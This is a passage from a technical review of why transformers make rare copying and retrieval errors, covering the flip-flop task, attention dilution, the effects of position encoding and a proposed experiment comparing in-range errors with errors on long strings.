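| Stored bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answer to the last read is 0, because the latest write was w 0. A model that gave the most recent bit or the most common one would answer 1. Only the reads have a predictable answer, so the main experiments trained and scored models on those alone.

Answering a read in the flip-flop task is much like taking one step in copying a repetitive string, since several earlier tokens look like the right one and the model has to choose among them. Liu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer can do the task. The first layer marks each bit that comes directly after a w, and the second attends to the latest marked bit. Larger transformers therefore don't fail for lack of capacity.

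### Making rare strings common

Every string in the main experiments has 512 symbols, or 256 instruction–bit pairs. Each training string began with a write and ended with a read. Of the instructions in between, 80% were ignores, 10% writes and 10% reads. The researchers then tested the models on strings with other proportions.

| Test strings | Share of ignores | Average writes per string | Reads tested |
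|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 26 | 26,508 |
| Sparse | 98% | 3.5 | 353,875 |
| Dense | 10% | 115 | 345,781 |

All three tests use the same length, so the models never have to handle a new position. Training could in principle produce any of the test strings. Sparse and dense strings only make it more common for a read to be far from the bit it needs or to have many competing writes.

Bits after earlier reads also show the stored bit, so retrieval can be hard when a read follows a long unbroken run of ignores. In the sparse test, nearly a third of reads follow a run of at least 50 ignores. This would happen about 50 times in the 160,000 strings of a standard training run. About one sparse read in ten follows a run of at least 100, but the chance that the training strings contain even one such case is roughly 1 in 2,000. When a model makes an error on a sparse string, it has therefore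 trained on strings of that length, but it may not have seen that kind of string.

### Results from 10,625 transformers

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers, including 500 copies of a six-layer model with 19 million parameters that differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary strings, every model that had trained successfully answered all 26,508 reads correctly. On sparse and dense strings, most models made sporadic errors.

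Error rates varied widely between seeds, and both the starting weights and the order of the training strings affected them. They also rose and fell during a single training run, even while performance on ordinary strings looked stable. Tests on ordinary strings alone could not have distinguished a reliable model from an unreliable one.

One-layer LSTMs with 133,000 parameters made no errors in any of 100 runs. They trained on a twentieth as many strings as the transformers. The task suits an LSTM because its state has to hold only one bit, while copying requires it to hold the whole source string.

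The researchers tried many ways to make the transformers more reliable:

- Longer training reduced errors on sparse strings but increased them on dense ones. Larger models were not consistently better.
- Position encodings with no trainable parameters helped on dense strings but had no clear benefit on sparse ones.
- Attention sharpening, which adds a penalty during training when a head spreads its weight over many tokens, cut errors about tenfold.
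- Heavy dropout on the token vectors, which randomly blanks out half of their numbers during training, reduced errors on sparse strings by a factor of about 100.

None of these changes eliminated the errors, even in combination. Training on an equal mixture of ordinary, sparse and dense strings worked best by a wide margin. In 6 of 25 such runs, the researchers found no errors. Finding none in the roughly 700,000 reads of the sparse and dense tests puts an upper bound of about 1 in 230,000 on the error rate.

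In the other 19 runs, each model still made at least one in-range error, even though its training now regularly included sparse and dense strings. Unfamiliar strings therefore can't explain all the errors, even if they explain most of them.

Glitches also occurred when the stored item could take more than two values, and most of these versions of the task had higher error rates. The researchers then tested pretrained models on an ordinary English version, with sentences such as "Alice turns the light off" for writes and "Bob eats a banana" for ignores. Models from GPT-2 to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX became less accurate as the text got longer. This test is weaker evidence about mistakes within the training range because it changed the length, and nobody knows how familiar such texts were to the models.

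### Attention spread too thin

One proposed cause is attention dilution, the same competition from other tokens that may weaken NoPE models on long strings. If the correct token's score leads all the others by 10 points, it gets 98% of the weight among 512 tokens, 69% among 10,000 and 18% among 100,000. Liu and colleagues proved that a long enough text will dilute any head's attention if the vectors it compares have limited length, because the head's weight matrices then set a maximum lead.

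Dilution doesn't always cause an error. A head can learn to give ignored tokens values that contribute nothing to its output. Their attention weight then only weakens the output, and a later step in the model can restore its strength. Older writes are more harmful because their values look just like the value the model needs. At a fixed length of 512 symbols, the number of competing writes therefore matters more than the number of tokens.

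This can make errors either very rare or common. Suppose the latest write leads every older write by 3 points, ignored tokens contribute nothing, and the model answers with whichever bit gets more weight. Each older write then gets about a twentieth of the latest write's weight, so the model answers wrongly only if older writes with the wrong bit outnumber those with the right bit by more than 20.

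For the head to make a mistake in an ordinary string with 26 writes, at least 23 of the 25 older writes would have to hold the wrong bit, which happens in about one in 100,000 strings. In a dense string with 115 writes, at least 68 of the 114 older writes would have to hold the wrong bit, which happens in about one in 40. The head has the same weakness in both cases, but it causes mistakes about 2,500 times as often in dense strings.

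Small differences in the lead have a large effect on the error rate. Raising the lead from 3 points to 4 makes the error impossible in the ordinary string and rarer than one in a million in the dense one. If different seeds produced slightly different leads, their error rates could differ by orders of magnitude, as they did in the experiments. Real models have many heads and layers, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism but don't predict actual error rates.

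### Strong attention to the wrong token

Dilution spreads a head's attention weight over many tokens. A head can also put almost all its weight on one wrong token, because it has to score writes above other tokens and also score the latest write above earlier ones.

Liu and colleagues analysed this problem in a model with one layer and one head, whose position encoding is a number that grows steadily along the string. When such a head answers from position *i*, its score for an earlier token at position *j* includes the term

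$$(c + a\,i)\,j,$$

where *c* and *a* depend on the trained weights. Each place later in the string is therefore worth *c* + *ai* points, and this bonus changes as the model moves along the string.

Suppose writes score 10 points more than other tokens, *c* is 0 and *a* is 0.00002. At position 500, the most recent token gains about 5 points over a write at the beginning, so the head still attends most to the write. At position 834, the gain is about 14 points, and the head attends most to a recent token that carries no information. If *a* is negative instead, the advantage of later tokens shrinks and eventually reverses. With *c* = 0.01 and *a* = −0.00002, the head attends most to the latest write up to position 500 and to older writes after that.

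The researchers proved that this kind of model can be correct at every length only if *a* is exactly zero. Training on strings of one length need not make *a* exactly zero, because small values work just as well at that length. In one of their examples, a model trained on strings of 500 symbols shifted its attention to recent, irrelevant tokens towards the end of a string of 834 symbols.

The researchers also saw strong attention to the wrong place in short strings. A one-layer model trained with attention sharpening sometimes focused on an early write instead of the latest one. They suggest that early writes are easier to learn because they are visible from more later positions. The problem was more common when half of the training symbols were writes than when a tenth were.

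Sharpening helps when the correct token has the highest score but by too small a margin. If another token has the highest score, sharpening gives that token even more weight. This could explain why sharpening removed most but not all of the errors.

### Why the errors are hard to trace

A third explanation, which Liu and colleagues reject as a full account, is that a transformer looks only at the last few tokens, as a simple statistical model of text would. Such a model would have to guess on most sparse strings, but the transformers usually got these right. Looking only at recent tokens also wouldn't explain errors on dense strings, where the needed write is close by.

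The remaining causes can occur together. A six-layer model with eight heads per layer has 48 heads, far more than the task needs, and several may each do part of it. The model may retrieve an older write because its position gives it a small advantage and many similar writes take weight from the correct one. Removing either problem might correct that answer without making the model reliable. The incorrect answers also didn't cluster at any one distance from the last read or write, as they might have if there were a single cause.

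Attention maps are of limited help in finding copying mistakes because a model can answer correctly with an untidy map. In some models without sharpening, the largest weight fell on a wrong token although the answer was correct. A token's contribution depends on its value as well as its weight, and later layers can change the result. A model can also solve the task by attending to many writes that hold the right bit instead of only the latest.

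Liu and colleagues suggest that glitches cause some of the errors that large language models make when they reason from a given text. They do not test this, partly because it is hard to identify which part of a large model should behave like a flip-flop.

### Tests of newer transformers

Later studies found that position encoding largely determines which flip-flop strings cause errors. In *TRA*, Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained small four-layer models with four random seeds per design and counted the strings that the models answered without error.

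| Model | Ordinary | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 100% | 0.15% | 99.97% |
| RoPE | 100% | 100% | 72.8% |
| Forgetting Transformer | 100% | 100% | 93.4% |
| Threshold Relative Attention (TRA) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The low NoPE score on dense strings exaggerates the difference from RoPE. A dense string has about 115 reads and a sparse one about 3.5. If a string counts as correct only when every read is correct, and errors are independent, NoPE gets about 5% of dense reads wrong, while RoPE gets about 9% of sparse reads wrong. NoPE's difficulty with dense strings makes sense because NoPE gives a head little help in distinguishing the latest write from nearby ones.

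TRA addresses both dilution and the conflict between content and position. It first removes every token with a match score of zero or less, then counts distance only among the remaining tokens. If only writes remain, the latest one is always the nearest, no matter how many ignores came after it. Opper and colleagues call TRA the first transformer to fully solve the flip-flop test. After training on lengths up to 50, TRA also copied 98% of random digit-like strings of 200 to 300 symbols, while RoPE copied none.

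In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), models with ALiBi solved both the sparse and dense versions of the task almost perfectly, but RoPE models did poorly at eight times the training length. *PaTH Attention* (2025) replaces RoPE's fixed rotations with transformations that depend on the tokens in between, so a new write can change how strongly the model responds to older ones. A model with one such layer and two heads solved the task almost perfectly. *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024) proposes adding recurrence to transformers as an alternative to attention sharpening.

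*First Passage Attention* (Yuxuan Liu, October 2026) tested one-layer models on strings of length 256. A run counted as a success if its error rate was at most 1%. RoPE transformers failed in all 15 runs. LSTMs succeeded in all 15, as did the Forgetting Transformer, in which each token can reduce the weight of everything before it, and two designs that let later tokens suppress particular earlier ones. The RoPE result is weak evidence about rare glitches, because a single layer may not be enough for an ordinary transformer to do the task at all.

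These studies confirm that standard transformers can be perfect on ordinary strings but unreliable on rare ones, and show that attention can do much better when newer tokens can cancel older ones. But the 1% limit in *First Passage Attention* is much looser than the original standard, which counted a single error in hundreds of thousands of reads as a failure. A model within the 1% limit can still make far more errors than would be acceptable in copying long identifiers.

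### Llama and Qwen models copying filler text

The best evidence of similar mistakes in pretrained models comes from Veitsman and colleagues' test with scrambled Lorem Ipsum. Errors began almost exclusively at ambiguous tokens, which have more than one possible successor. In one example, the source sentence ended with "tempora magnam", but the copy continued with "velit neque", then repeated the sentence and ended it correctly. "Velit" had followed "magnam" earlier in the paragraph, so the model had apparently continued from the wrong occurrence of "magnam".

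Flip-flop strings contain the same kind of ambiguity, since w can be followed by 0 or 1. The researchers treat the flip-flop task as equivalent to one of their own retrieval tasks, in which a model must return the token after the last occurrence of a given token. In copying, by contrast, the right occurrence can be anywhere in the source.

The model may have matched a context too short to distinguish the occurrences of repeated text, or it may have had enough context and still retrieved the wrong token. Only the second would be an error in an otherwise adequate procedure. The first explanation is plausible because the researchers repeated some sentences up to four times within the paragraphs. To tell which occurred, they could count how many of the tokens just before each error also came just before the wrong continuation elsewhere in the paragraph. A match of two or three tokens would suggest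 a retrieval failure, while a match of 30 would suggest that the text was ambiguous.

It is also unclear how many errors would fall on ambiguous tokens by chance. For the Llama models, a typical paragraph contained about 32 ambiguous tokens and 40 unambiguous ones, counting each token only once. Ambiguous tokens occur at least twice by definition, so they may fill well over half of the paragraph's 500 places. But even if they filled 80%, about a fifth of randomly placed errors would begin on other tokens, and the researchers found almost none there.

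The models copied all 500 passages from research papers perfectly. This limits the failure rate to about 0.6% per passage, which is reassuring for ordinary prose but does not rule out rare mistakes.

Veitsman and colleagues also call the errors of their fine-tuned GPT-2 model "glitches", but they measured those errors on inputs longer than any in training and included only runs whose training loss had reached zero. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether fine-tuning removes mistakes at lengths seen in training.

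Fine-tuning on forward copying strengthened the induction heads, which directed more of their attention to the next source token. To disable these heads, the researchers stopped each source token from passing information to the token after it and saved the resulting keys. They then substituted these keys when the model was copying, so the heads could no longer find a token by the one before it.

Forward copying collapsed as a result, but the test strings had no repeated letters and so no ambiguous tokens. The experiment therefore can't show whether induction heads also cause the Lorem Ipsum errors, or whether other heads normally help them select between occurrences of a repeated token and occasionally fail.

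## Whether long-copy errors resemble the rarer mistakes

Researchers who use plentiful long-string failures to study rare in-range mistakes rely on this argument:

1. Strings beyond the training length produce many copying failures.
2. These failures have the same cause as in-range mistakes.
3. So whatever explains or repairs the long-string failures also explains or repairs in-range mistakes.

Most models often fail on long strings, but whether these failures have the same cause as the rarer in-range mistakes may vary by model. Even a shared cause shows that the two kinds of error are alike only if it accounts for most in-range mistakes.

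Suppose two unrelated faults each cause one error per 200,000 tokens within the training length, for a total of one error per 100,000. Beyond the training length, one fault becomes 200 times as common and the other stays the same. Long strings then produce about one error per 1,000 tokens, and the unchanged fault causes about one in 200 of those errors. Someone who examined 100 long-string errors would probably not see the unchanged fault, and fixing the other fault completely would still leave half of the errors within the training length.

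The flip-flop tests by Liu and colleagues used a safer form of amplification because they kept the length fixed. Adding length can introduce faults that don't exist at familiar lengths.

### Four tests of resemblance

Errors can resemble each other in four ways, and a match in any one of them can mislead.

| Test | What to compare | How a match can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Form | whether the copy swaps a token, skips or repeats a stretch, or stops early | unrelated faults can all end a copy early |
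| Trigger | what comes just before the first error, such as a repeated context | long strings contain more repeats, so more errors follow one by chance |
| Internal cause | which head or stored signal changes the outcome when the experimenter alters it | one signal can carry several kinds of information |
| Response to a repair | whether a change that removes errors in one range also removes them in the other | retraining can act on two faults at once |

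The evidence is mixed on whether long-copy errors take the same form as the rarer mistakes. When Llama and Qwen models miscopied Lorem Ipsum, they often continued from the wrong occurrence of a repeated word. The RoPE model that Shimizu and colleagues trained made much the same mistake on a string one word past its training length. But the transformers that Zavoral, Variš and Bojar tested on long strings mostly copied correctly and then stopped too soon.

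### Attention in two failed copies

Wen and colleagues make the most direct comparison of internal causes. They examined two failed copies from their small RoPE model, which has two attention heads in the first layer and one in the second. One string had 100 tokens, the training length, and the other was longer.

An attention map shows how much weight each token gives to every earlier one. If the model copied purely by position, the last layer's map would show a single diagonal, with each copied token attending to its counterpart in the source. On the 100-token string, the last layer also gave large weights to wrong tokens nearby, at regular intervals.

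In the first layer, attention to the markers around the source string formed stripes, which Wen and colleagues interpret as position matching. Attention at a fixed distance formed diagonals, which they interpret as context matching.

All of these patterns reappeared in the longer string, but the stripes became patchy once the copy passed the training length and eventually broke up. The paper's main text emphasises the similarity between the two failures, and an appendix describes the difference. If the interpretation is right, ambiguous contexts contributed to both failures, but the model lost track of its position in the string only during the longer copy.

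The broken stripes are the more convincing half of this evidence. Liu and colleagues point out that attention weights set an upper limit on how much one token can depend on another, so a weight near zero shows that a head takes almost nothing from a marker. When the weight is large, the rest of the model still may not use what the head retrieved.

The diagonals are harder to interpret. In any one copy, the distance from a written token to the next source token is constant, so position matching and context matching both produce a diagonal at that distance. A diagonal one place back could come from a previous-token head, which is half of an induction circuit. Recording the same head on strings of several lengths, and on strings that repeat in different places, would help distinguish these explanations.

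RoPE could also explain the regular spacing of the wrong tokens, without involving context. In standard RoPE, the fastest pair of numbers turns by one radian per place, so it returns to nearly the same angle about every six places. A head attending to the right token may therefore give some weight to tokens six or twelve places away, whatever they are. If the experimenter changed the string and the extra weights stayed in the same places, RoPE's rotations would be the more likely cause, whereas context matching would be more likely if the weights moved with the repeats.

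Wen and colleagues show no attention map of a successful copy to compare with the two failures. The same untidy attention might appear in every copy the model gets right, in which case it can't explain why these two went wrong. They also didn't alter any of the attention patterns to see whether the copy changed.

Results from such a small model may not carry over to large ones. Altabaa and colleagues found that pretrained language models can do some tasks that small transformers trained from scratch can't, and fail on some that the small ones can do.

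In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) provide some of the missing causal evidence for large models, though on a different task. They gave nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and then asked who loves pie. They replaced each model's internal state at the last token with its state from a different prompt, chosen so that retrieval by position and retrieval by content would lead to different answers.

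The models relied only partly on position. With 20 pairs or triples in the list, position alone determined the answer at the beginning and end, but it accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle, where many of the other answers were close to the right position. The positional signal got weaker as the list grew. These lists are far shorter than the texts such models train on, so the positional signal can be imprecise even when the input isn't over-long.

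### Failures that grow smoothly with length

Repetition makes copying worse both below and above the training length limit. The standard encodings that Guo and colleagues tested did badly on long runs in sequences just under the limit, and repeated stretches also cause errors well beyond it. Attention dilution could also affect both ranges, since competition from other tokens increases gradually with length.

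A gradual fault can still produce a steep fall in accuracy. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suppose that attention is always slightly wrong, that the errors add up along the text, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. They treat the total as a random vector with *q* components, each drawn from a bell curve whose width grows in proportion to the length *c* of the task. The accuracy is the chance that the vector stays shorter than the threshold. With *q* = 2, their formula reduces to

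$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - e^{-1/(r c^2)},$$

where *r* measures the noise per token.

Suppose half of all outputs are wrong at some length. The formula then gives an error rate of 6% at half that length and one in 65,000 at a quarter of it. If tokens failed independently at a constant rate, these rates would be 29% and 16%. So the same cause can make errors common on long inputs and very rare on short ones, and the argument from long strings depends on this possibility.

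Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using eight tasks and 200,000 prompts. The tasks included arithmetic, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and reversing a list, which is close to copying backwards, but none was plain copying. They fitted *q* and *r* separately for each model and task, and the formula matched the results well in almost every case.

The fit is weaker evidence about rare mistakes than about common ones. Most points on the curves use 200 samples, and even 200 correct answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of 1.5%. On list reversal, Flash also did worse on short lists than the formula predicted. A second source of error that matters mainly on short lists could explain this, but so could a slight inaccuracy in the two-parameter formula.

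The formula failed completely for Gemini Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made it follow a digit-by-digit procedure, the formula fitted the results. The argument would also fail for a copying model that changes methods with length, because its errors on long strings would come from a method it doesn't use on short ones.

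### Failures with no counterpart at familiar lengths

Some long-string failures clearly have causes of their own. The clearest case is the collapse of Guo and colleagues' value-rotation models just past 5,005 letters. No string within the training range is long enough for the remainders to repeat, so even a complete explanation of the collapse would not explain any mistakes the models might make at familiar lengths.

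RoPE has a similar problem with unfamiliar angles, which probably explains why Lindqvist and Orvieto's transformer collapsed at 8,192 tokens. ALiBi can also fail at long distances. *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026) examines underflow, in which a distant token's attention weight becomes too small for the number format and is rounded to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic this happens when a token's score is roughly 90 below the highest score. A head with a slope of 1/2 subtracts that much after 180 places, and a head with a slope of 1/256 after about 23,000. As the string gets longer, more heads give the source token zero weight.

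Sharp drops in accuracy at the training limit are also hard to explain by accumulated noise. Variš and Bojar's model went from a perfect score at 11 to 15 symbols to zero at 16 to 20. Even if its true failure rate at 15 symbols was 2%, Raju and Netrapalli's formula with *q* = 2 would give a failure rate of only 11% at 20 symbols.

Ambiguous contexts may well cause errors in both ranges, but many of the worst collapses have other causes. If a model has both problems, nearly all of its long-string failures could come from those other causes, which would make them unsuitable for studying in-range mistakes.

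### What happens when training improves

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned each pretrained model three times on imbalanced strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. Their results include a test of whether repairs carry over, though they ran it to choose a learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. These are the exact-match scores for the 350-million-parameter models.

| Encoding | Learning rate | 1K tokens (in range) | 2K tokens |
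|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.00003 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
| RoPE | 0.00005 | 97.2% | 14.8% |
| RoPE | 0.0001 | 100% | 16.8% |
| 2D-RoPE | 0.00003 | 81.2% | 57.2% |
| 2D-RoPE | 0.00005 | 97.4% | 69.2% |
| 2D-RoPE | 0.0001 | 99.8% | 94.8% |

For RoPE, the highest learning rate removed every in-range failure in the test but left 83% of the longer strings wrong. Similarly, the 730-million-parameter RoPE model's in-range accuracy rose from 88.8% to 100%, but its accuracy at 2K rose only from 4.4% to 20.8%. The higher learning rate therefore didn't fix the main cause of failure on longer strings.

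Changing the encoding had the opposite effect. At the lowest learning rate, 2D-RoPE failed on nearly three times as many in-range strings as RoPE did, but on fewer than half as many longer strings. Choosing between the two encodings by their failures on longer strings would therefore have favored the one that was less reliable at familiar lengths.

A shared cause is more plausible in the 2D-RoPE rows, because accuracy rose substantially in both columns. If the error rate per token were constant, the in-range score at the lowest learning rate would predict 66% accuracy at 2K, not far above the measured 57.2%. For RoPE, the same calculation predicts 87%, but the model scored 9.6%. Once the encoding no longer breaks down, longer strings may produce more of the mistakes the model already makes. The prediction is less accurate at the middle learning rate, at 95% compared with a measured 69.2%.

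Each row comes from a single fine-tuned model, so small differences may be chance. The 2K strings also exceed two limits at once, one of which is the pretraining window, already filled by a 1,000-token source and its copy. A model that fails on 7% or 19% of in-range strings may just need more training, so its errors are poor evidence about the sporadic mistakes of a well-trained model. Still, the gap between the RoPE columns is far too large for these problems to explain, and it is a strong reason not to use RoPE's long-string failures to study in-range mistakes.

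### An experiment that could settle the question

No study appears to have compared in-range and long-string copying errors on all four tests, though several have done part of this work. Veitsman and colleagues came closest because they aligned miscopied text and disabled induction heads, but they didn't match errors from the two ranges.

A full comparison could go as follows.

1. Train several copies of a transformer, with different random seeds, on strings of 1 to 100 tokens. Pack several examples into each window.
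2. Collect failed copies of 80 to 100 tokens and of 101 to 130. Staying close to the limit keeps other differences small.
3. Record only the first error in each copy. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) models errors at different places in one output as influencing each other, so ten errors in one copy can't count as ten independent observations.
4. Pair each long-string error with an in-range error that has a similar amount of repeated context before it. Pair both with correct steps at the same point in similar strings, to provide the baseline that the Lorem Ipsum test lacked.
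5. Align the copies and compare the forms and triggers of the errors.
6. Swap internal states between failed and successful copies.
7. Apply a repair chosen from one range and measure its effect in the other.

The swaps need strings for which position matching and context matching lead to different next letters, as in *Mixing Mechanisms*. Suppose a model copying g h r c p t has written g h r c and should write p next. In a second run, it is copying p g t r c h and has written p g. The experimenter takes the internal state at the last letter written in the second run, puts it into the first run, and checks which letter the model writes next.

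| Next letter | What the inserted state probably carried |
|---|---|
| r | a count: two letters written, so take the third |
| h | a context: the last letter was g, so take the letter after g |
| t | an answer that the second run had already retrieved |
| p | nothing that changed the model's choice |

Testing a model that matches five letters requires longer strings that share at least five letters of context. The experimenter should also swap the outputs of individual heads. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) uses such swaps to study transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly. It warns that replacing a whole state can transfer several properties at once.

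After finding which heads carry the count and which carry the context, the experimenter can repair a failed copy one signal at a time. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) describes a good set of controls for this: swapping states in both directions between correct and hallucinated runs of the same prompt, trying correct states from unrelated prompts, and measuring how often a fresh run succeeds with no swap. A copying model that always writes its most probable token makes the same mistake every time it runs on the same string, so the correct run has to come from a nearly identical string, such as one with a single symbol changed far from the error.

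Causal tests are necessary here because a model can contain information that it doesn't use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) looked for three signals in models that process nested brackets: nesting depth, a distance, and which bracket must close next. All three remained detectable on sequences longer than those in training, though depth and distance became less clear. The study then disrupted each signal separately to measure its effect on accuracy. Researchers who detected a count in a copying model would need to run the same kind of test before concluding that the model copies by counting.

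If correcting the context signal fixed most failures in both in-range and longer copies, long strings would provide good evidence about in-range mistakes. If it fixed the in-range copies, but the longer ones recovered only when the experimenter restored the count, the failures would have two causes. The attention maps from Wen and colleagues make a mixed result more likely, with some long copies needing both corrections.

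The repair should change as little as possible. Retraining with another encoding alters the whole model, so it can remove errors for several reasons. Raju and Netrapalli used a lighter method to improve Gemini Flash's multiplication: they had it label every digit with its place in the number. With labels, Flash did better than Pro did with an ordinary prompt. A copying prompt could number the source symbols in the same way, which would remove the ambiguity of repeated stretches. The experimenter would have to check that the extra tokens didn't push the prompt past a length limit, and a model trained only on plain strings would first have to learn the labelled format.

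### What the comparison would cost

Collecting the in-range errors takes most of the effort. At one error per 100,000 tokens, 100 errors require about 10 million copied tokens, or 100,000 strings of 100 tokens. At one error per 1,000 tokens, 100 errors require only about 100,000 tokens. About one in eight 130-token strings would fail at that rate, so 820 strings would be enough.

This is feasible for a small model because teacher forcing finds the first error in a single pass over each string. Five random seeds bring the in-range total to 50 million copied tokens, and testing a repair on the same number of strings doubles it to 100 million. The model also has to process the source strings, which doubles the processing again.

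A hundred errors from each range are enough to detect large differences. If 95% of in-range errors but only 70% of long-string errors followed a repeated context, the gap would be about five times its standard error. Distinguishing 95% from 90% would take around 430 errors from each range, which would require testing about 43 million in-range tokens. A repair that cut in-range errors from 100 to 50 would be clearly detectable, but a cut from 100 to 80 could easily be chance.

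Commercial models are more expensive to test. Raju and Netrapalli spent about $11,000 on 200,000 prompts, or five to six cents each, using models that reasoned before answering. At that price, 100,000 short copies would cost around $5,500. An outside tester could compare only forms and triggers, because they can't swap a commercial model's internal states and usually don't know its training lengths.

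If in-range errors are as rare as one in 10 million tokens, collecting 100 of them takes a billion tokens even in a small model. The experimenter could then replace some of the errors with near-misses, where the right token scored only slightly higher than the next-highest-scoring token. This works only if errors are extreme cases of near-misses, which the experimenter can check on the first few dozen real errors.
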